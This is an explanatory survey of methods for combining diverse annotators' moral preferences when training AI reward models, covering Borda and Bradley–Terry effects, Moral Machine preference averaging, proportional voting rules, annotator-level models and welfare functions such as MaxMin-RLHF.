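Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard training with a penalty on large scores is not robust to near-copies of answers, and proposed a weighted loss as a remedy. Their method represents each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data, and the loss for each comparison is multiplied by the weights of both answers. In their example, the space is a square with answers at three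 corners, which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer very close to one of the answers weighted 0.375 gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, instead of doubling that corner's influence. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

The weighted loss ranks answers by a weighted Borda score. If A and C each have a third of the total weight and the nine versions of B share the remaining third, B leads again by 0.65 to 0.53. The scores are lower than before because comparisons between versions of the same answer now count as ties. Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding a sufficiently similar answer hardly changes any of the scores if annotators' opinions vary smoothly across the space and every pair has enough comparisons.

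This method requires the developer to decide what counts as similar. C could be a separate position or a weaker version of B, since both begin with a word to the husband. If the developer's measure leaves C with 12% of the space, B wins, and if it leaves C with 8%, A wins. The usual measures compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. "Tell her" and "don't tell her" may have similar embeddings even though people's opinions of them differ greatly, and the proof's assumption of smoothness would then fail. The developer must also decide which possible answers the space contains. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method shifts the work from finding duplicates to specifying when two answers are close.

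There is little evidence on how often near-copies cause problems in practice. Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, art replaced romance as the topic with the highest average score when near-copies were added, but with the weighted loss the scores barely changed. The researchers built the datasets to show this effect and drew no conclusion about how common it is. In real datasets an answer often appears in only one comparison, so they suggest grouping similar answers first, which again requires a measure of similarity.

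### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers B to C, an unrestricted reward model scores B higher. B does at least as well as C against every other answer and wins their direct comparison, so it has the higher Borda score. Real reward models, however, calculate all their scores from shared features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can make a reward model give a higher score to an answer that every annotator thinks is worse.

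Here is a version of their example with numbers filled in. The reward model sees two features of each answer, which we can call frankness and gentleness, and its score is a weighted sum of them:

| Answer | Frankness | Gentleness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | 2 | 1 |
| Near-copy of D | 1.99 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| Near-copy of E | 0.99 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of F | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Sixty annotators value frankness and gentleness equally, and 40 simply dislike frankness. The near-copy of F is slightly less frank than F and gentler by a larger amount, so all 100 prefer it to F. On every other pair they split 60 to 40. The best fit for these splits spaces the scores of D, E and F evenly, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. A weight of 0.27 on frankness is enough to produce these scores, so the weight on gentleness ends up close to zero. The reward model therefore scores the near-copy about 0.003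 below F because it is less frank, which reverses the only preference that all the annotators share.

The mistake barely increases the loss because the two answers are so alike. To correct it, the model would have to weight gentleness at least half as heavily as frankness, which would push D and E too far above F and worsen the fit on all the comparisons between them.

The proof assumes that the features are fixed, that the score is linear in them, and that each annotator's own ranking could come from a linear score. It also assumes that the developer has complete rankings from every annotator, so collecting more data wouldn't help. It covers the Bradley–Terry loss and most other convex losses. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not estimate how common they are.

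Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that a more flexible model would not necessarily avoid the problem. The same failure can occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters stay within suitable bounds. Three annotators and two features are enough to produce the failure. However, the proofs fix the size of the model first and then construct a set of answers on which it fails. The example for polynomials of degree 2 needs 8 answers, and the one for degree 10 needs 112. The proofs also don't cover models that learn their features during training, as large reward models do.

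In all these examples the reversed answers have almost identical features. With β at 0.1, reversing F and its near-copy changes the policy's odds by only about 3%. The theorems therefore give little reason to expect a reward model to put an appalling answer above one that everybody likes. A greater worry is that the features may miss a moral difference that people see clearly, such as whether a promise was sincere. Two answers could then have nearly identical features but seem very different to the annotators.

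Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure as the result of a limited budget for the model's weights. When annotators disagree, large score gaps in either direction increase the loss, which limits the total size of the weights. Common types of comparison, and comparisons between very different answers, have the most influence on how the model allocates this budget. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons point evenly in all directions in the feature space and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. The condition is idealised, but it suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing or reweighting their comparisons while keeping the standard loss.

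Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the result to written principles, treating each principle as an annotator. An answer could then score higher than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. They consider this setting more realistic because three principles will agree on a comparison far more often than a thousand people will.

Ge and colleagues showed that if majority labels are taken before training and form a consistent ranking that the model can represent, the model will reproduce that ranking. But they also proved that no linear rule based only on which side has the majority can always respect unanimity, because such a rule treats 100 to 0 and 51 to 49 alike. Even the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgements, can violate unanimity when the ranking has to come from a linear score.

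Ge and colleagues' own solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds a ranking from the top:

1. List every pair on which the annotators are unanimous, and rule out any ranking that reverses one of them.
2. Among the answers that some linear score could put first without breaking this restriction, choose the one that wins the most majority contests.
3. Keep that choice and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

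The rule satisfies both properties and can be computed in reasonable time by checking at each step whether a suitable linear score exists. It needs only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority, which a developer could estimate from a sample. But it ranks a fixed list of answers rather than minimising a loss, so it can't simply replace the loss function in a standard training run. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical result, not as a competitor to existing methods.

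### Majority cycles and richer features

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the majority's preferences. Suppose a third of the annotators rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares in a Bradley–Terry model, A's score must exceed B's by 0.69, B's must exceed C's by the same amount, and so must C's exceed A's, which is impossible. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Rules such as maximal lotteries assign probabilities to answers instead of scores, so they don't have to turn the cycle into a ranking.

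Even with majority labels, adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer ranks first. Suppose most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each answer wins one comparison, so the three are tied. If a near-copy of C is added, B beats both versions of C and takes the lead.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied how such cycles interact with a reward model's features. They measure how far the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest loss any predictor could achieve given the true shares, and split this excess into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the features fail to distinguish answers that people judge differently. Agreement cost arises when the features do distinguish them, but no single set of scores fits the preferences this reveals.

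In their example, which uses the same cycle, A and C share one feature and differ in another. A model with only the shared feature must give A and C the same score. Averaged over the answers this model can't distinguish, every preference comes out at 50 to 50, so equal scores appear to fit perfectly, and the whole excess of about 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. A model with both features can distinguish all three answers, but no set of scores can fit the cycle. This model has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057.

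Dong and colleagues proved that as features become richer, the minimum embedding loss falls while a lower limit on the agreement cost rises. They found the same pattern in simulated data and in people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, where the total excess was often lowest with a moderate number of features. Adding features while keeping the existing ones cannot worsen the best achievable total, because the model could ignore the new ones. Where the total rose, something else must have contributed, such as imperfect fitting. None of the datasets contained moral judgements, so they don't show how often moral majorities form cycles. But the excess splits exactly into these two parts, so a developer can't get rid of this kind of disagreement by giving the reward model a better understanding of the answers.

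### Broad acceptability or blandness

The affair case has no cycle. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but training on raw labels still puts B first. Some people would see this as a fault and others as a strength.

One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the compromise that no group of annotators strongly objects to, and note that polarising answers score lower under this rule. This is attractive for a chatbot that gives everyone the same advice. The 55 still get an answer in which the sister learns the truth within a week, and the 45 avoid the answer they like least.

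The standard criticism, which the survey also reports, is that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones. For example, three firm pieces of advice might each be the favourite of a third of the annotators, while everyone ranks a fourth answer, "only you can decide", second. If each group splits evenly over which of the other two firm answers to rank third, the vague answer wins with a Borda score of 0.67, against 0.44 for each firm one, even though it was nobody's first choice. A model trained this way might learn to avoid taking a position on any moral question.

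However, the Copeland rule picks the vague answer too, because two thirds of the annotators prefer it to any given firm one. Either rule can favour a bland answer when support for the distinctive answers is scattered. The rules pick different answers in cases like the affair, where most people agree on a favourite that a large minority strongly dislikes.

In those cases the argument for Borda depends on what people mean by ranking an answer second. Some of the 55 may think that a week's delay hardly matters, while others may see it as helping to deceive her. Comparisons record both views in the same way. Borda estimates the strength of a preference from how many answers a person ranks below a given one, and B's advantage comes entirely from C, which may be on the list only because a language model wrote it. The case for Borda is therefore much better when someone has chosen the candidate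 answers to represent each main position once than when a model has simply generated the list. Ratings would be more direct evidence of how strongly people feel, if raters use the scale in similar ways.

The choice also depends on the role the developer has given its annotators. If they hold authority in Coyne's sense and the developer has promised them majority rule, A should win, and training on raw labels breaks that promise without anyone deciding to. If the developer wants advice that as many people as possible could accept, the same 100 rankings reasonably support B.

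## Learning each person's judgements first and combining them afterwards

A reward model trained on pooled labels does not learn who gave which label. In the case of the unfaithful husband, it learned what share of people preferred each answer in each comparison, but not that the annotators formed two camps of 55 and 45 with opposite views of answer A. A developer can keep this information by fitting a separate model to each person, which predicts how that person would judge a new case, and combining the models or their predictions afterwards. The developer then chooses the rule for combining people explicitly, and can change it without collecting new judgements. This approach requires enough judgements from each person and a model that captures how they decide.

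### Averaging people's preferences

The best-known attempt used the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018 in which Awad and colleagues asked millions of people around the world what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. Each dilemma offered two outcomes. For instance, the car could hit a barrier and kill several young passengers, or it could kill two elderly people on a crossing. In the same year, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed that a car could decide such cases by consulting a model of everybody's answers. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, divide the proposal into four steps:

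1. Collect data. Each person compares pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a model of each person. The developer describes every outcome by a list of features, such as the number of people saved, and finds a preference vector for each person, which is a list of weights, one per feature. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. The weights should give the outcomes the person chose higher scores than the ones they rejected.
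3. Summarise. The developer averages the vectors.
4. Decide. When a new dilemma arises, a voting rule picks the winner from the rankings that the summary model predicts. In practice this is the outcome to which the average vector gives the highest score.

Suppose the brakes fail and the car can save either its two adult passengers or one child who is crossing against the lights. Three people have these weights:

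| | Per person saved | Per child saved | Per lawbreaker saved | Score for passengers | Score for child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cal | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Ben and Cal would save the passengers, but the average vector favours saving the child because Ana's weight for children is ten times theirs. Averaging the vectors gives the same result as averaging the scores, so it resembles the mean ratings described earlier and has a similar weakness. In a model fitted to choices, large weights mean that a person chose predictably, not necessarily that they cared more. If the developer first rescales the three vectors to the same length, their average favours saving the passengers.

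The choice of voting rule in the last step hardly matters if the summary model's majority preferences always form one consistent order, without cycles. Fioravanti and colleagues proved that many well-known rules then pick the same winner. They see this as an advantage for designers, who can defend a decision by citing the merits of all these rules. But it also means that the third step has already determined how much each person counts.

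### How much a minority gets

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how often a minority gets its way under this procedure. They imagined two groups, with everyone in a group sharing the same vector, and gave all vectors a length of 1 so that only their direction matters. The minority's share of the disputed cases then follows from the angles between the vectors:

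1. Subtract the features of one outcome from those of the other. A group prefers the first outcome if this difference points less than 90 degrees away from the group's vector. If the difference is equally likely to point in any direction, two groups whose vectors are θ degrees apart disagree in θ/180 of all cases.
2. The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors. Call its angle from the majority's vector φ. By the same reasoning, it goes against the majority in φ/180 of all cases, and these are exactly the disputed cases that the minority wins.
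3. The minority's share of the disputed cases is therefore φ/θ.

If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the angle φ comes from

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

With a minority of 30% and an angle of 90 degrees between the groups, tan φ is 0.3/0.7, so φ is 23.2 degrees and the minority wins 23.2/90 of the disputes, or 26%. For other angles:

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Angle from the majority to the average | Minority's share of disputes |
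| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |

The minority always gets less than its 30%, and its share is smallest when it disagrees most. At 150 degrees, most of its vector points directly against the majority's, and that part shortens the average without turning it. At 180 degrees, the whole vector does this, so the minority gets nothing.

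Still, honest averaging treats this minority better than a majority vote on each dilemma, which would give it nothing at any angle. The exact percentages also depend on differences between outcomes pointing in all directions equally often. Real dilemmas, built from numbers of people and yes-or-no facts, won't satisfy this exactly, so the minority's true share could be higher or lower. Feffer and colleagues accept that real groups are not uniform but argue that variation within them would not eliminate the problem.

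The minority does much worse if people misreport their preferences, although it gains if it is the only group to do so. By exaggerating its differences from the majority, a minority of 30% can turn the average up to 25.4 degrees away from the majority's true vector. If the groups are 60 degrees apart, this would raise the share of disputes the minority wins from 28% to 42%. But whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true vector, so that it wins every dispute. If the groups are 90 degrees apart and the minority is honest, the majority only has to tilt its report 25.4 degrees away from the minority's.

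Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two sides reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own report. No equilibrium exists if the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size. With a 30% minority, this happens once the angle between the groups' preferences reaches about 155 degrees, and with a 45% minority, about 125 degrees.

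In this analysis, people report their vectors directly. The researchers argue informally that group members need not coordinate if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Paid annotators usually know neither, and they can influence their vectors only by how they judge the pairs they are shown. Strategic reporting is a more realistic worry in a public consultation, where campaigners can find out how others are likely to answer and tell their supporters what to choose.

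### Votes, turns and lots

A developer can count the prediction of each person's model as one vote on every new dilemma, instead of averaging the models. This approach is called virtual democracy. Ana then gets one vote like everyone else, however strongly she feels about children. If the population consists of two uniform groups, the larger one wins whenever they disagree, but in a more varied population the majority can include different people from one dilemma to the next.

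The result of a virtual vote depends on how accurately each person's model predicts their judgements. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the Moral Machine has only 13 comparisons per respondent, too few for an accurate model of one person. Suppose that 55% of people favour an outcome and that each person's model predicts their vote correctly 75% of the time. The outcome's expected share of the predicted votes is 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25, or 52.5%. If the errors are independent, an electorate of 100 models picks the wrong side about a quarter of the time, but one of 10,000 almost never does. A larger electorate doesn't help if the errors favour one side. If the models are right about 75% of the outcome's supporters and 90% of its opponents, its predicted share falls to about 46% and it loses, however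 many people take part.

Virtual voting can also be combined with a rule that shares out decisions over time. Under the rules that Chandak and colleagues study, a group that makes up 30% of the voters and always agrees should approve of at least about 30% of the decisions. One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, gives every voter voting money at the same steady rate and sets the same price for every decision. The outcome whose supporters can first pay for it together wins, and they then spend that money.

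Suppose the same seven people disagree with the same three on ten dilemmas, each person receives 1 unit a day, and a decision requires 21 units. The seven collect enough for a decision every three days, and the three every seven days. The majority therefore wins the first two decisions and the minority wins the third. Over all ten, the minority wins three.

Chandak and colleagues used Moral Machine data to test five rules designed to share out decisions among voters. Models of individual people would have been too inaccurate, so they fitted one model to each of 197 countries and treated the countries as voters. They also trained a combined model on 100 responses from every country. They then generated 100 decisions with 100 possible outcomes each, and each country voted for the outcome its model ranked first. The combined model picked the same outcome as a simple count of these votes in 84%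 of the decisions. The five rules agreed less often with both the combined model and the vote count. They spread satisfaction more equally across the countries and raised it at the 25th percentile.

The 84% figure suggests that training a single reward model on balanced data does not blend people's views in proportion to their numbers. However, the experiment was small, and the researchers chose outcomes on which countries disagreed because random ones produced very similar preferences. They measured satisfaction using the models' predictions rather than by asking people. Each country had one vote regardless of population, and each country's model pooled its residents' judgements, so a minority within a country could still lose every time.

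There is also a moral objection to taking turns. In the example with ten people, the car would treat the third dilemma differently from the second, even if they were identical, only because the minority had saved up enough money. A hiring committee can reasonably alternate between research fields, but a pedestrian can fairly ask why the car didn't treat her like the previous pedestrian. The best reply is that a permanent minority would otherwise have no influence on decisions that affect it. This reply is stronger when the decisions concern different questions, because each group can then get its way on some of them without the system treating identical cases differently.

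Feffer and colleagues discuss two further methods. One takes the median of each weight separately. A single person can't gain by misreporting, but with two uniform groups the median is always the majority's vector. The other draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. On average, this gives the minority influence in exact proportion to its size, and nobody has a reason to lie, because anyone's report may become the decision. Critics object that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else's preferences, which is hard to defend when lives depend on the result.

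For two uniform groups, with a minority of 30% at an angle of 90 degrees to the majority, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Minority's share of disputes | Can misreporting pay? | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average vector | 26% if everyone is honest | Yes, for both groups | A majority that exaggerates can win everything |
| Majority vote on each dilemma | 0% | No, with two outcomes | A fixed minority never wins |
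| Median of each weight | 0% | Not for one person alone | A fixed minority never wins |
| Proportional rule | About 30% over many decisions | Yes | Identical cases can get different verdicts |
| One person at random | 30% on average | No | The result depends on luck |

### Modelling individual annotators of text

A chatbot's answers don't come with a short list of features, so the developer can instead use a language model's embeddings and add a small component for each annotator. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) tested this approach on 35,108 tweets. Its 23 trained annotators had marked which of five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) a tweet expressed or violated. They did not judge whether anybody had acted wrongly.

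The researchers compared an ordinary classifier based on the language model BERT with two extensions. The smaller one adds three numbers per annotator, which make the model more or less likely to predict that this person would label a tweet as upholding a value, violating it or not mentioning it. The larger one gives each annotator a full set of weights for interpreting the text. The researchers scored predictions of individual annotators' labels with the F1 measure, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ordinary classifier scored 62.6, the smaller extension 66.8 and the larger one 72.8. The larger extension improved most on authority and purity, two of the three values on which the annotators agreed least.

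Much of the disagreement was therefore predictable, so it is unlikely to have been only random error. But predictable differences aren't necessarily moral ones. The smaller extension performed about as well when the researchers replaced its learned numbers with a simple measure of how often each annotator used each label. Someone who rarely marks tweets as moral may just interpret the task more strictly.

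When the researchers combined the annotators again, the larger extension did substantially worse than the ordinary classifier, while the smaller one did about as well. They ran all 23 annotator models on each tweet, averaged the predicted probabilities and compared the result with the real annotators' combined label. The average annotator had labelled only about a seventh of the tweets, and some groups of annotators had few or no tweets in common. Many of the models therefore had to make predictions on subjects for which they had not been trained on any of their annotator's judgements. A developer who plans to combine individual models should give annotators a shared set of items.

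Modelling each annotator separately also lets a developer choose whose predicted judgements to consult when the system is used. Jury learning, a method from 2022, lets the developer specify the make-up of a jury, fills the seats from the modelled annotators and combines their predicted verdicts. If 70% of women and 30% of men among the annotators would call a comment toxic, a jury of six women and six men would on average split evenly, while a jury of nine women and three men would lean 60 to 40 towards "toxic". Changing the jury has much the same effect as changing the annotator weights, but it needs no retraining, and anyone who can see the jury list can see whom the developer chose.

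### Several reward models instead of one

Many preference datasets don't record who made each judgement, so a developer can't use them to model individuals. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) proposes training a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, that reproduces the spread of opinion without matching any model to a real person. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that answer.

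In the case of the unfaithful husband, two reward models are enough to reproduce the 55% who prefer A to B, the 55% who prefer A to C, and the unanimous preference for B over C. One ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 0.45. The single Bradley–Terry model predicted that only 37% would prefer A to B.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one question where the split on every pair is known, but the researchers proved that an approximate one can be small. Keeping the average squared gap between predicted and actual shares within ε requires a number of models at most proportional to 1/ε. In practice, they train the first reward model on the observed shares and each later one on the remaining error, adjusting the weights after every addition.

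They tested ensembles of up to eight models on four datasets of general preferences. None of the datasets was specifically about moral questions, and one used scores from models instead of human ratings. On new questions, ensembles of two to four models usually had a smaller error than any single model could achieve if it always fully backed one answer. This comparison is lenient because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model doesn't have to fully back one answer. If people split 60 to 40, a model that fully backs the majority has a squared error of 0.16, but a Bradley–Terry model can express the 60% through its score gap. The comparison is fairer for the policy trained on those scores, because training with a small β turns even a modest gap into near certainty.

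The models in an ensemble don't correspond to the real groups among the annotators. Suppose half the annotators rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if half ranked B over A over C and the other half C over A over B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the annotators in the second, but the comparisons alone can't distinguish the two. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't show how many people would put an answer first on a longer list.

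With an ensemble, the developer must also decide how the chatbot should use the different verdicts. After the developer trains one policy on each reward model, the chatbot can present all their answers, merge them into one, use the policy that best fits the user, or choose a policy at random according to the weights. In the example of the sister's husband, this last option, the random draw again, would give answer A to 55% of people who asked the question and answer B to 45%. Halpern and colleagues suggest random draws for creative work, and think that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions.

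They also proved that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. Removing these models protects users from extreme views, but the test measures only how often a model disagrees, so the developer could also remove models that reflect a small religious minority's considered position.

### Whether people decide by adding up weights

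Preference vectors assume that people have stable weights and add them up. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) questions this using interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants discussed which facts about patients mattered, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain, their time on the waiting list, their dependants and any serious crimes.

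Half the participants treated a feature in a way that a single weight can't express, such as by applying a threshold. One thought it mattered greatly whether a patient had any dependent children, but not whether there were one or two. A linear score multiplies the number of dependants by a fixed weight, so the second dependant adds as much to the score as the first. For others, the importance of one feature depended on another, so that dependants counted only if they or the patient were young. Some decided hard cases on one feature and ignored the rest.

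A developer can fix some of these problems by adding features, such as a yes-or-no entry for having any dependants. But the participants needed different fixes, and averaging weights makes sense only if everyone's weights refer to the same features. Virtual voting works better here because each person's model can take its own form as long as it produces a vote.

The interviews don't show that linear models predict people's choices badly, because Keswani and colleagues were studying how people reason, and three choices per person are too few to test predictions. Many participants thought that weighing up features came closest to their own method, although they couldn't give precise weights. Two of the comparisons came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when asked again, so the interviews probably contained more hard cases than a typical dataset. People may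 also describe their own decisions imperfectly. If a model only has to predict verdicts, misrepresenting someone's reasoning may do little harm in familiar cases, but it gives less reason to trust the model in unfamiliar ones.

The other findings affect any method that models individuals. During the interview, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant, and six were unsure of their judgements. A model fitted to the participants' first answers would have recorded opinions that some of them gave up later in the same interview. But an interviewer's questions can influence people, so later answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

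*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that prompts people to reflect on their judgements. It shows a person examples of an AI system's behaviour and asks for comments. It then suggests which features the person seems to be relying on and others they might consider, and the person can revise their view. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the paper's studies, takes the whole conversation as input and judges new cases as that person would, so nobody has to write down a vector.

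In two studies with 30 participants in total, the system with reflective dialogue was 9 to 12% more accurate than a similar system without it. Only the second study, with nine participants from one university, used Moral Machine dilemmas. Each participant labelled the 50 test scenarios after the conversation, so the system's suggestions could have changed how people judged and produced some of the gain.

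## Choosing between the total, the worst-off and other welfare functions

Separate models of each person or group let a developer predict who would welcome an answer and who would object to it. When one group's gain is another's loss, the developer also needs a welfare function, a formula that combines each person's benefit into a single score. "Benefit" here means how good a person judges an answer to be, on some numerical scale. For example, the annotators who judged the case of the unfaithful husband gain nothing from the advice, but they approve of it to different degrees.

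### The sum, the minimum and the product

Suppose an answer gives n people the benefits u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. Most proposals use one of these formulas:

- **Sum:** u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, which economists call utilitarian welfare. It ranks answers in the same order as the average.
- **Minimum:** the smallest of the n benefits, so only the worst-off person matters.
- **Product:** u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, or Nash welfare. It ranks answers in the same order as the sum of the logarithms, and it works only if every benefit is above zero.

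Halpern and colleagues compare an even answer, which gives everyone 2, with a split answer, which gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. For two people, both answers total 4, so they tie on the sum. The even answer has the higher minimum (2 versus 1) and the higher product (4 versus 3), so it wins under both of those rules. With 100 people, the sums still tie, but the even answer's product is nearly 1.8 million times as large.

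All three rules can be expressed with one formula, which raises each benefit to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, as p approaches 0 it ranks answers as the product does, and as p becomes very negative it approaches the minimum. The split answer scores 2 at p = 1, about 1.73 near p = 0, 1.5 at p = −1 and close to 1 when p is very negative, while the even answer always scores 2. By setting p, a developer decides how much priority to give the worse-off.

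Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) also consider the average benefit minus α times the standard deviation in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. This penalises inequality directly, but it can rank an answer higher even though it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. With α = 2, the split answer has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, while an answer that gives everyone 1 scores 1 and ranks higher.

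### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

Each rule makes a different assumption about how people's scales relate. Suppose that the first of two people gets 3 from the split answer and the second gets 1, and that the developer then changes the second person's scale:

| Change to the second person's scale | Sum | Minimum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Tie (4 to 4) | Even answer (2 to 1) | Even answer (4 to 3) |
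| Multiply by 10 | Even answer (22 to 13) | Split answer (3 to 2) | Even answer (40 to 30) |
| Add 5 | Tie (9 to 9) | Split answer (3 to 2) | Split answer (18 to 14) |

The sum requires a point to be worth the same to everybody, but it doesn't matter where each person's zero lies. The minimum requires the developer to know who is worse off overall, so both the units and the zeros matter. The product needs no common unit, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person, such as an answer with no value.

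Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on each group's scale. Adding 5 to every score in one group's Bradley–Terry reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group appears to be worst off. A developer could set the starting policy's average score to zero for every group, so that "benefit" means improvement over that policy. A group that the starting policy already served badly would then get no extra priority. It is also doubtful that the groups' scores share a unit, since large score gaps, like large preference weights, may only reflect predictable choices.

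### What each rule does with the affair

Suppose that comparable ratings exist after all. In one version of the affair case, 55 people rated "tell her today" (answer A) at 5 and "give the husband a week" (answer B) at 2, while the other 45 rated A at 2 and B at 4. A chatbot can also give A on some occasions and B on others, and the rules then recommend different mixtures:

| Rule | How often the chatbot gives A | Average benefit to the 55 | Average benefit to the 45 | Overall average |
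| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 100% | 5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| Product | 80% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Minimum | 40% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Maximising the sum counts everyone's approval equally and produces as much of it as possible. Critics object that it ignores who bears the losses. If the 45 had rated A at 1, the lowest rating on the scale, A would still score higher, 3.2 to 2.9.

Supporters of the minimum can reply that nobody should have to accept 2 points when another policy would give everyone 3.2. The rule protects a minority however small it is. But if only one person in 100 held the minority view, maximizing the minimum would still mean giving A 40% of the time. The other 99 would each lose 1.8 points so that one person could gain 1.2. Maximizing either the sum or the product would mean giving A every time.

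A group that dislikes everything has even more control. Suppose this one person rates A at 1 and B at 1.5. He is worst off whatever the chatbot does, so maximising the minimum always selects B. He gains half a point, while the other 99 each fall from 5 to 2. This control gives people another reason to misreport their preferences. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes imposing costs on annotators that make honest reporting their best option.

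The moral argument for the minimum is also weaker here. Philosophers who give priority to the worst-off, as John Rawls did, usually mean people with the least income, opportunity or power. A minimum over reward models protects the group that approves least of the answers, which could be rich and influential.

The product of people's benefits is a compromise between the total and the worst-off. Raising one person's benefit from 1 to 2 exactly makes up for another's fall from 4 to 2, so gains to people who have little count for more, but the number of people affected still matters. The product's weakness is that it depends on where the scale's zero is set. Someone whose benefit is close to zero can outweigh many others, and a developer can change whether anyone is close to zero by shifting the scale.

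### Training a policy under each rule

The sum is the easiest to implement. The developer multiplies each group's reward score by a weight, such as its share of the population, adds the results and trains the policy on the total. To use the product instead, the developer could maximise the weighted sum of the logarithms of the groups' average benefits. At each step, this weights each group by its population share divided by its current benefit, so groups that benefit less count for more relative to their size.

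Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed a procedure for the minimum. It doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to which group, but it does need to know which annotator made each comparison:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
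3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
4. Calculate the average score that the current policy earns from each group's reward model, and find the group with the lowest.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point. Then return to step 4.

In the paper's small experiment, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews when trained on a single reward model, and reviews that were both positive and short after MaxMin training. These two preferences are easy to satisfy together, unlike the choice between telling a sister today and waiting a week.

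The larger experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times the size of the second, accuracy was 72% for the first and 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing. On three datasets, policies trained on such unbalanced data beat the starting model only 45 or 46% of the time by the smaller group's standards. MaxMin policies did so 56 to 60% of the time, and the larger group did no worse.

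However, the researchers learned the groups' reward models from equal numbers of users. The single reward model trained on equal numbers is therefore a fairer baseline, and its policies reached 52 to 54%. The remaining gain of 2 to 8 percentage points could be chance, since there were only 50 test questions. The baselines also didn't include a plain sum of the two groups' scores, so the experiment can't show whether any gain came from taking the minimum or from having two reward models. No person made any of these judgements, which concerned style rather than morality.

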